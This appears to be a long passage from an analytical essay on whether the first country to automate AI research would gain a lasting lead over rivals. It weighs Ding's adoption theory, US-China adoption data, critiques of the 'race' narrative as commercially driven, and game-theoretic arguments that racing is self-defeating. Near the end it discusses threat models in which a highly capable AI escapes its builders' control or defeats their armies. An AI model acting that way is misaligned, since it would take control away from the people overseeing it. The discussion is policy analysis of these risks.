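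Ding's first case is Britain between about 1780 and 1840. To explain Britain's rise, he draws on economic historians who give more weight to the spread of iron machinery across many kinds of work than to inventions in cotton textiles, such as the spinning jenny, which the usual account credits. Britain's rivals had better higher education for scientists and expert engineers, but Britain had mechanics' institutes and similar associations that taught applied mechanics to a much wider group of people. Drezner (2025), in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarises another part of this account, in which trade associations supported engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

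The second case is the United States between about 1870 and 1914. The key technology was machine tools, which made interchangeable parts possible. American companies used machine tools in almost every branch of industry, though they did not build the world's most sophisticated machinery. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much machine horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Ding attributes this partly to technical institutes and the land-grant colleges, which trained many mechanical engineers, and partly to common standards for things like screw threads. Universities also trained chemical engineers, whose methods spread to industries as different as glass, petroleum and food processing.

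In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people in the West expected it to overtake the United States. The leading-sectors theory would have supported that expectation, but Japan did not overtake the United States. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's book from the Foundation for American Innovation, gives his explanation that America was better at getting computers into ordinary workplaces and had far more software engineers and computer scientists to do it.

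Ding's theory would be contradicted by a country that overtook the others by dominating a few new industries while its rivals adopted the new technology more widely. A country that adopted widely and still fell behind would also count against it. The American case tests the theory fairly well, because the best machinery and the widest use of machinery were in different places. Britain tests it less well, since it led in both invention and adoption. Japan's property and share prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, so slow adoption of computers is not the only possible reason for the disappointing decades that followed. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a country that is already productive can afford more machines.

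Ding has only three cases, and all concern economic leadership over several decades. Even if he is right about each, his theory is of little help in judging whether a country could use a lead of months to win or prevent a war.

If the theory does apply to AI, it weakens the case for American efforts to stop inventions from leaking to China. Ding thought in 2024 that preventing leaks was unfeasible and that the attempt led the United States to neglect its real advantage, though he thought the country was already well placed to stay ahead. He wanted more money for community colleges and for centres that help small manufacturers adopt new technology. On this view, the country that speeds up AI research could still come out ahead, but mainly because of engineers who don't do AI research.

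### Why adoption takes so long

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general account of slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. A company can release a better model in a day, but a hospital or a bank has to test it, work out who is responsible for its mistakes, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff. These steps take even longer where errors are dangerous.

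Electric power in factories is one example. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned whole factories around electricity.

China had a similar experience with DeepSeek. After the company's success in early 2025, newspapers around the world reported that Chinese hospitals, state companies and local governments were rushing to use its model. According to a November 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika republished in Russian, analysts found some months later that many organisations had bought a self-contained machine with the model installed and had never connected it to their other software. Small hospitals often had no system that could collect the data the model needed, and many rural ones still kept patient records on paper. By comparison, 95% of American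 doctors use electronic records. The model was free to copy, and its quality had little to do with these problems.

### What China's plans say about general AI

The Chinese government's published plans emphasise the use of AI. In August 2025 it issued the AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, which follows the pattern of an "Internet+" programme from 2015. The initiative covers industrial productivity, innovation, the ageing population and the export of Chinese technical standards. The government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to a Foreign Policy article that Minval Politika published in Russian as *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* ("The AI race is getting out of control"). Nobody outside the government seems to know exactly what it will count towards these percentages.

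Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that AI+ doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, has one cautious phrase about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase may sound more dramatic in English than in Chinese, because the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a technology with many uses. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which it would probably have to do for a large state project to build AGI.

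Some Chinese companies are more ambitious, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer's article plays this down because their investment is a fraction of what Western companies spend. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will be enough and thinks true AGI will need to interact with the physical world.

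These plans are good evidence that the Chinese government has not publicly organised its economy around a race to AGI. They are weaker evidence about any secret programme or about what the government would do after a breakthrough. A private company could also automate AI research even if the work did not appear in any five-year plan. The government's emphasis on using AI may be partly due to the American export controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money.

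### Who is ahead in adoption

Many observers say China is ahead in the wide use of AI, which matters a great deal if wide use decides the outcome. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, said in October 2026 that China was "many steps ahead" in bringing AI into the real economy. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* takes the same view. It mentions that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users, that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and that China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

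The Foreign Affairs article takes the opposite view. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones on average, and the American market for business software is about ten times the size of China's. Small firms usually get AI through these products because they want something standardised that is easy to install and update. American universities and companies also work together more, helped by a 1980 law that lets universities profit from patents on their research. Central planning may even slow China down. For example, "global cooperation" is one of the AI+ priorities, and local officials who follow the plan closely might move money towards that vague aim and away from health care, where AI has already proved useful.

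CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* includes two surveys that measure use more directly. The table below lists them alongside some of the figures from the Foreign Affairs article.

| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using AI, McKinsey survey, March 2025 | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) | CSIS |
| Working-age people using AI, Microsoft estimate, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% | CSIS |
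| The same estimate in numbers of people | 150.4 million | 57.9 million | CSIS |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2023–24 | 38 | 150 | Minval Politika |
| Doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 2022 | about 50,000 | about 34,000 | Minval Politika |

The United States is level with China or ahead of it in AI use per person, while China has far more users in total. Ding's theory is about productivity across an economy, so the share of people and firms using AI is probably the better test. The American lead in suitable universities may be shrinking, since Ding's figures in 2024 were 159 to 29. Some of the other evidence for an American advantage is older than the current generation of AI, such as the comparison of joint research by universities and companies, which covers 2015 to 2019. Downloads and robots are not much better as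 measures, because a downloaded model may go unused and most industrial robots do not need advanced AI. An American edge looks more likely than a Chinese one on these figures, but nobody has yet shown that either country is getting much more work out of AI than the other.

Dan Wang has shifted towards favouring America's chances for a different reason. In The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, he writes that he used to think China was better placed in the long run because it had more electrical power and more researchers, and was better at coordinating the use of AI across its economy. He still considers these strengths formidable. But the United States now has about seven times as much computing capacity as China, the gap is widening, and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

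Wang's change of mind matters for the argument about wide use, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to train it. A country might copy a rival's model within months and still lack the chips to run it in every office and factory. A shortage of compute could slow adoption too, in which case the country with the best models would also be ahead in using them.

### What if the technology improves itself?

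The main reply to Ding is that none of the technologies he studied did its own research. Machine tools made parts for other machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design chips, but people had to come up with the improvements. If AI systems did that work, a country's lead in invention might grow much faster than any lead in his cases. AI might also speed up adoption, for instance by writing the software that connects a hospital's records or doing the work of engineers a country has not trained. A broad base of skilled people, which explains much of Ding's history, would then be less of an advantage.

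Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead, but only if it improved exponentially, which they doubt it will. Returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and under AI's known scaling laws, each equal step in a model's performance requires multiplying the resources used to train it. They expect the final limits to be hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may do better. (Wang says China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States.) If self-improvement is limited in these ways, competitors would catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves.

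Their case is in one way stronger than they make it, because exponential growth alone would not widen a lead. For the lead to widen, each doubling would have to come sooner than the last, as in the earlier software illustration. But the scaling laws describe what happens when developers put more resources into a given method, while an automated researcher would look for better methods. And a rival that is certain to catch up eventually could still be in danger before it does.

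Even very fast research would not remove every obstacle to wide use. Someone would still have to put the rural hospital's paper records into a computer, and doctors would need reasons to trust the results. Much of Ding's argument about economic leadership could therefore still hold if AI research were automated. But a government that wanted to break into a rival's military networks would need far less than wide use, perhaps only one capable agency with the best model. Furman agrees that being first matters in this case.

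## The case that the claim is speculation serving commercial interests

Much of what outsiders know about automated AI research comes from the companies trying to build it, which need investors, customers and friendly governments. Some critics therefore distrust the claim before they consider chips or growth rates. They charge, often together, that supporters present an untested prediction as fact and that people repeat it because they profit from it. These charges need separate evidence, because people can make sound or baseless forecasts whether or not they profit from them.

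### An untested prediction

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes both charges in Noema's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025). He traces the idea of self-improving machines back through Good to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, and points out that both men were extrapolating, not describing anything they had observed. He thinks later writers repeated the idea so often that it came to seem self-evident. He also notes that since the middle of the twentieth century researchers have kept promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades", which is soon enough to justify heavy investment now but too far off for anyone to be held accountable if the prediction fails.

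The missed dates are a good reason to distrust confident timetables, although they don't show that the current ones are wrong. Some of the current ones are also easier to check. OpenAI, for example, has set March 2028 as its date for an automated researcher, which is soon enough that people will still remember it if the company misses it.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) says that nobody had observed any of the things Good's argument requires in the sixty years since he made it. El Louadi was writing in November 2025, and on this question a year-old observation may already be out of date. The lack of observations is also weaker evidence against a speed-up than it sounds, because people who expect one to begin once AI can do nearly all of the research would not expect to see it before then. Critics can fairly reply that this makes the prediction very hard to refute in the meantime.

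The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, disputes the impression that experts agree. It cites a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that the matter isn't settled, but the question covered only one route to AGI. AI that automates AI research might fall short of AGI in other respects, or rely on methods nobody was using in early 2025.

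Lindsay (2025), who works on cybersecurity and international affairs at Georgia Tech, complains in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that the predictions are too vague to be wrong. His example is a book in which Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and two co-authors write that AI will leave leaders unable to trust their best intelligence, but also that machines will kill with hardly any uncertainty. Lindsay compares talk of AGI to a logical contradiction, from which anything follows. The example is a little unfair, because a missile can be accurate while a spy's report is false, but a forecast of both order and chaos would still be hard to disprove. Grba (2026), in a survey of speculative thinking about AI, also finds much of it vague and full of unfounded assertions.

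Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". This forecast is as untested as the ones he attacks, and more confident than most of them. By AGI he means one system that exceeds humans in every cognitive area, and his main reason for doubting it is that computers don't care about anything and cannot make moral or institutional commitments. But a machine may not need to care about anything to find a better training method. Lindsay himself mentions that developers at Anthropic already use Claude to help write the software for new versions of Claude.

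The AI Now Institute also cites the Strategic Computing Initiative as a precedent. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, seeking general advances in AI. Its backers hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The institute says everyone now regards the programme as a failure, even by its own standards. So fear of a foreign rival has persuaded an American government to pay for advances in AI that did not arrive. This is only one case, though, and 1980s machines are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

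The charge of speculation seems right about politicians and executives who present a permanent lead as certain. It is weaker against Davidson, who calls his essay speculative and lays out assumptions that others can challenge. Nobody can test in advance whether the first country to automate AI research will dominate the others, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether AI speeds up research today and how quickly rivals catch up.

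### Whether China is in the race

The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a narrower criticism, of the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and hopes to use it to gain permanent dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Elsewhere he calls it a "dangerous fiction". Amadori and colleagues similarly point out that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. On that view, the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them based in the United States.

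Transformer's May 2026 article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, supports this with evidence from China's published plans, which emphasise the use of AI. Its author wrote the underlying paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor, among others, so agreement between the article and Ó hÉigeartaigh is not independent confirmation.

If he is right about China, most of the claim would still hold, because a country can pull ahead of a rival that isn't trying to keep up, probably more easily than if the rival were trying. But much of the reason to hurry would disappear. An American government that believed China was not racing could spend longer on safety without expecting to lose its position.

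Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the fiction could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which American talk of dominance persuades Chinese leaders that they have to compete for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also cites an NBC News report from October 2025 about China starting to talk about superintelligence. In a few years, it may be hard to tell whether the Americans who warned of a race predicted it or helped to start it.

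### What talk of a race can bring

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a technology will soon solve every other problem, other aims can wait and almost any harm seems acceptable. For example, the institute cites Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's harm to the climate. He said people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, and the institute understands his reasoning to be that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

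Rivalry with China makes the claim seem more urgent. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it brings them support from their own government and perhaps others. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

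Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was using the argument by April 2018, when senators questioned him about the leak of users' data to the consultancy Cambridge Analytica. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked about regulation, Zuckerberg said that companies should get special consent for features such as face recognition, but that American companies needed room to innovate or they would "fall behind Chinese competitors", as VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook’s biggest problems* reported. Senator Dan Sullivan asked a friendly question, whether Zuckerberg could have started Facebook from a dormitory in China (Abramson, 2018). Zuckerberg mentioned China's strong internet companies and then, according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*, called them a "strategic and competitive threat".

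Transformer's article presents the two remarks as a single argument against regulation, which makes them sound more deliberate than they do in context. But Zuckerberg had prepared to bring up China. He left his notes on the table during a break, and an Associated Press photograph of them shows his planned response to any proposal to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies" (described in Barr's *Facebook’s China Argument Revealed in Zuckerberg’s Hearing Notes*). The warning about face recognition had some basis. Quartz pointed out that China had three face-recognition companies worth a billion dollars or more, while the United States had none. Years later, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, alleged before the Senate that the company had misled Congress about its own dealings with the Chinese government (transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams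 Testifies on Facebook’s Courtship of China*).

By 2024 companies and investors were using the argument to oppose rules for AI itself. California's SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer. In Washington, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found a common belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests by doing what they already do. One speaker warned senators against adopting China's regulations. Opponents of regulation could therefore cite China both as the rival that would benefit and as the example to avoid. *Mutually Assured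 Deregulation* records that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at another Senate hearing, in May 2025. Senators from both parties talked at that hearing about beating China.

Altman reportedly used a stronger version of the argument to seek public money. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, says that from 2017 he repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he said, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that Altman was using it as a sales pitch. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.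 All these accounts rely on reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discussed it with Kate Klonick in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026), so they don't confirm one another.

The companies that did win large defence contracts made a more conventional case. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country which brings new technology into warfare most quickly and effectively wins. Scale AI received a $249 million Department of Defense deal in 2022. The software company Palantir, whose chief executive Alex Karp also warned about China and Russia, won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period. Transformer's article gives these figures but does not show that the warnings led to the contracts, and the department may have wanted the software anyway.

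OpenAI used the goal of beating China to support many requests in its submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright restrictions on training data. By Transformer's count, the submission mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that OpenAI used the race to argue against copyright rules. The businessman Kevin O'Leary used it to argue for land and energy. According to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, he told a CNN panel that if Americans wanted China to take over their democracy, they should "just stop building data centers". Residents of Box Elder County in Utah are fighting his plan for a nine-gigawatt data centre.

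The claim is also aimed at investors. In a report for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant writes that the idea of AGI helps companies keep raising money, sell products to businesses and attract staff. Anthropic's pitch deck used the claim about a lasting lead as a reason to fund the company. O'Sullivan thinks that investors who believe a company is building humanity's last invention stop judging it by normal business measures. He expects these investors to keep the profits if the breakthrough comes, and the public to bear much of the cost of the data centres and the industrial policy that supported them if it doesn't.

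Shortly after he published *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name. Transformer reports that the fund now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He has put money behind his forecast, which suggests he believes it. But the fund can profit if enough money flows into data centres, whether or not any country ever gains a lasting lead, and an essay that calls for a trillion-dollar build-out helps attract that money.

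The argument has now reached election campaigns. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates). Transformer reports that it has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

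These cases show that talk of a race is useful to many companies, but few involve the claim that AI will speed up its own development and leave everyone else behind. Zuckerberg was talking about social networks and face recognition, Wang about how quickly armies adopt technology, and O'Leary about a building site. That stronger claim appears most clearly in Aschenbrenner's essay and Anthropic's pitch deck, and perhaps in what Altman told the intelligence officials. So the lobbying record is much better evidence about talk of a race with China than about the prediction of a runaway lead.

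### Chip makers and laboratories want different things

Companies disagree about what follows from the claim, which suggests that it doesn't simply serve "the industry". Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic little, because it sells models, not chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stronger controls.

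The Trump administration has mostly sided with the sellers. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips because otherwise China would have more reason to make its own. He defined victory as the world using American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". These officials still spoke of a race but dropped the idea of an intelligence explosion. Phenomenal World (2025) gives a commercial reason for the change: American technology companies had made what money they could under the export controls and were looking for customers abroad.

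Nvidia profits enormously when people believe that AI will transform everything. But if a lead of a few months in AI could decide who rules the world, no sensible American government would let Nvidia sell its best chips to China. Nvidia therefore does best if governments believe that AI is very important but not decisive, which is roughly what it tells them. Anthropic's position serves its own interests just as well. When each company describes the race in a way that helps its business, critics have reason to suspect all of them.

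A more innocent explanation for part of this pattern is that people choose employers partly by what they already believe. The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, so they believed that AI might soon be very powerful before they started the business. People who think the danger is imaginary are less likely to join them. The opinions of a company's staff can therefore match its interests without anyone having shaped those opinions to fit, although colleagues who all agree are also less likely to notice a weak argument.

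Companies are not the only source of the story of an AI race. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that government actors and policy commentators largely drive it, because they see AI as important to national security. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would become "the leader in the world", a remark that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) treats as typical of the growing talk of an arms race. The request for a Manhattan Project for AGI also came from a congressional commission rather than a company.

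But governments and companies are hard to separate. Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 warned about China's progress and recommended a fivefold increase in military spending on AI. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. Defence officials with no product to sell can also gain a great deal from a threat, because they have budgets to protect.

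### The critics have backers too

Transformer states that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds the centre where the article's author works as a journalist. The foundation is concerned with global catastrophes, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts its spending on AI safety research at $336 million. The foundation once gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. It also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the organisations behind Sytsma's simulations and *When AI Builds AI*.

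According to Transformer, this network of people and institutions helped bring the idea of a decisive lead into the Biden administration. This criticism of its own funder makes the article more believable. But the article also concludes that talk of a race hinders international cooperation on dangerous AI, a conclusion that a foundation worried about catastrophes would presumably welcome.

The critics also have stakes in this debate, though far smaller ones than a share in an AI company. The Berggruen Institute publishes Noema. Common Dreams is funded by donations, and its article calls on critics of the race to join the movements against data centres. The AI Now Institute has warned about the AI arms race narrative since 2019, and its earlier work named the technology industry and the defence establishment as the narrative's loudest promoters. The institute wants stricter rules for technology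 companies, which would be easier to get if politicians stopped worrying about China.

The critics can agree that companies exploit fear of China, but they disagree about whether AI itself should be feared. O'Sullivan and the AI Now Institute regard warnings of human extinction as part of the same hype as promises of abundance, because both make AI look all-powerful. Transformer's article takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously and objects to the race partly for that reason. On O'Sullivan's view, the foundation's spending on safety would add to the hype, while on Transformer's, the world would need more safety work, which the race makes harder.

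### What a motive can show

None of this makes the claim false, since a company can profit from a claim that is true, as a drug company does when its drug works. Good described the intelligence explosion decades before there was an AI company to benefit from it, and Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he added rivals to the idea. O'Sullivan, who tells much of this history himself, answers that an old idea can still owe its present influence to money. He points to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, whose wealthy supporters paid for research on superintelligence and whose members took jobs in government. This may well explain why officials heard about the intelligence explosion rather than some other theory, but it isn't evidence for or against the theory.

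Many of the people who repeat the claim probably believe it. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accepts reports that many at OpenAI and Anthropic think humanity's fate depends on winning a race. He thinks they are wrong, and that the belief is dangerous because people who hold it care less about the damage they do along the way. The critics could therefore be right even if nobody is lying. Investors and governments give more money to those who promise more, and sincere believers may attract most of it.

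A company that is raising money would probably tell investors that its lead will last whether or not that was true, so the statement by itself is very weak evidence. Its motives matter much less if it publishes a method that others can repeat. Anyone can also read China's AI+ Initiative or check how long DeepSeek took to release a reasoning model without trusting OpenAI.

A company's motives matter most when the evidence stays inside the company, as much of the evidence for this claim does. Only the laboratories know in detail how much of their research AI already does, how much faster it makes them, and what their unreleased models can do. They can also choose what to publish and when. In the story about China's Manhattan Project, the officials could not judge the claim from Altman's confidence, and they learned something only when one of them investigated. Outsiders can't investigate a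 laboratory's internal records unless the laboratory lets them in.

### When companies ask to slow down

In 2026, company heads called for a slowdown, which seems to weaken the critics' case. People who exaggerate the power of AI for money would seem to have little reason to ask for less of it.

Lindsay wrote in 2025 that the firms that stand to gain from AGI also ask for safety rules, which would make it harder for new companies to compete. According to the AI Now Institute, warnings about existential risk draw attention to the systems they are meant to restrain and encourage the idea that America must keep these systems from China. O'Sullivan thinks that by warning of disaster, company heads present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build the technology. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus says he believes that predictions of imminent AGI have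 had a bad influence, even though many of the people who made them wanted to prevent harm.

The charge of commercial interest has some merit, but it is too broad. Critics say a company wants profit whether it asks for fewer rules or more, so neither request is evidence for the charge. A stronger version would predict which rules a company will ask for and which it will oppose.

The most useful test is how much the company would give up. A licence that requires a large legal department hurts a small competitor more than it hurts OpenAI, so self-interest easily explains a request for one. An offer to slow down if everyone else does commits the company to nothing until everyone else agrees. The commercial explanation is much less convincing when a company stops a profitable activity while its rivals carry on, or gives outsiders access to records that might embarrass it, although even then it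 may gain in reputation or avoid a lawsuit.

The same test applies to individuals. An employee who leaves a well-paid job to criticise a laboratory usually has less to gain from exaggerating than its chief executive. In 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly attacked its approach to safety. But people who leave can acquire new commercial interests. After OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published an essay and then moved to a hedge fund.

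## The case that racing defeats itself even if the prize is real

Some critics accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner predicts, at least for the sake of argument, and still think a government would be foolish to race. They grant that superintelligence would give its owner power over every rival, but argue that so large a prize would make the race extraordinarily dangerous for the winner as well as the losers. By racing they mean prioritising being first to superintelligence over nearly everything else, including safety. A country that only wants to keep a general lead in technology isn't racing in this sense.

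### Where the racers' own assumptions lead

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) borrow two assumptions from supporters of racing. One is that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this requires a sudden leap in military power that also defeats nuclear deterrence, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or step in before it was complete. The other is that governments understand what superintelligence could do and act rationally to protect their own survival. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman ask what else would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

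Racing increases the risk of war, as Aschenbrenner also recognises. China's leaders would have to stop an American project before it left them defenceless. They might hit data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict, although the results of a war game mostly reflect what its players find plausible.

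They see three ways in which a country might race without much danger of this. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the country would have no need to hurry. It might hide its progress, which would be difficult for a project that needs so much electricity, equipment and staff. Or its rivals might hold back because they thought they could still win. In that case the race would be very close, and the leader would not have the spare time that Aschenbrenner wants it to spend on safety.

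If China can steal American AI research, the United States loses its lead, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack. These are probably not the only two outcomes. China could steal enough to feel safe without catching up, and fear of nuclear retaliation might restrain it even if it could steal nothing.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is more doubtful that a government would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and few would start a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might persuade a government to take a similar risk.

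The paper also describes a less deliberate route to war. A government can count its rival's aircraft and missiles, but it has no comparable way to measure what AI adds to an army. In a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, both governments could believe they would win. One might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI makes submarines and missile launchers easier to find, their owners will have to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. This route seems more likely than the more deliberate one, because it doesn't require any leader to believe in superintelligence.

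The winner could also lose control of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but argue that a decisive advantage would make it both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat those of the country that built it. Such an advantage also requires very rapid improvement, and the methods that control one system may fail on a far more capable one before anyone can develop new methods. A slower route to dominance, like the economic growth in Davidson's model, would leave more time, but they expect rivals to see it coming and respond by copying the technology or using force.

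The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood depends on how difficult control turns out to be. If the methods that work on today's systems keep working on much better ones, speed matters far less.

A third danger would remain even if the United States won and kept control, because its victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Whoever ran the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Amodei wants courts and legislatures to have some control over military AI, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could design such arrangements properly during a hurried, secret project.

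### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Supporters of racing can accept all these dangers and still say they have no choice, because a rival will race whatever they do. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state does better by racing whether or not its rival does. Critics answer that the dangers change the payoffs, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how many points a state gets in each of four situations, first as supporters of racing see it and then as critics do.

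| Who races | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only this state | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both of the critics' columns, a state does best if neither side races, and it should race only if it expects its rival to. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, both states holding back and both racing, because in either case neither state gains by switching alone. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. That likelihood has to be more than one in nine on Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and more than one in three on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. Both pairs of writers chose their numbers as illustrations, so neither fraction is an estimate of the real threshold.

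Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach their column in stages. They lower the value of a race between both sides from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not achieve domination. After these two changes, racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, so a state never does worse by racing. It has a reason to hold back only after the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The argument therefore depends on cooperation being possible and valuable, as the dangers alone are not enough.

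The main disagreement is over the value of racing while others hold back. A government will prefer sole possession of superintelligence to mutual restraint if it thinks it could keep control of the technology, avoid a war and preserve its own institutions, or if it wants dominance for its own sake. In either case, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman exclude the desire for dominance by assuming that states mainly want to survive.

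### What speed does to safety research

Many supporters of racing put their hope in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers or users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that misaligned AI is only one of five ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could add up to a general collapse. People could also hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until nobody was in charge. Perfectly aligned AI would remove only the first danger. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however good the models are.

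Racing may hinder alignment research. Some people argue that slowing AI down would slow safety work just as much, because researchers learn a great deal from studying the most capable models and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the pace of AI progress. Safety researchers then have half as long with each generation of models before a more capable one arrives, so they do less safety work at every level of capability. Automating safety research with AI might make up the difference, but a company in a close race would be tempted to use most of its AI workers to build the next model.

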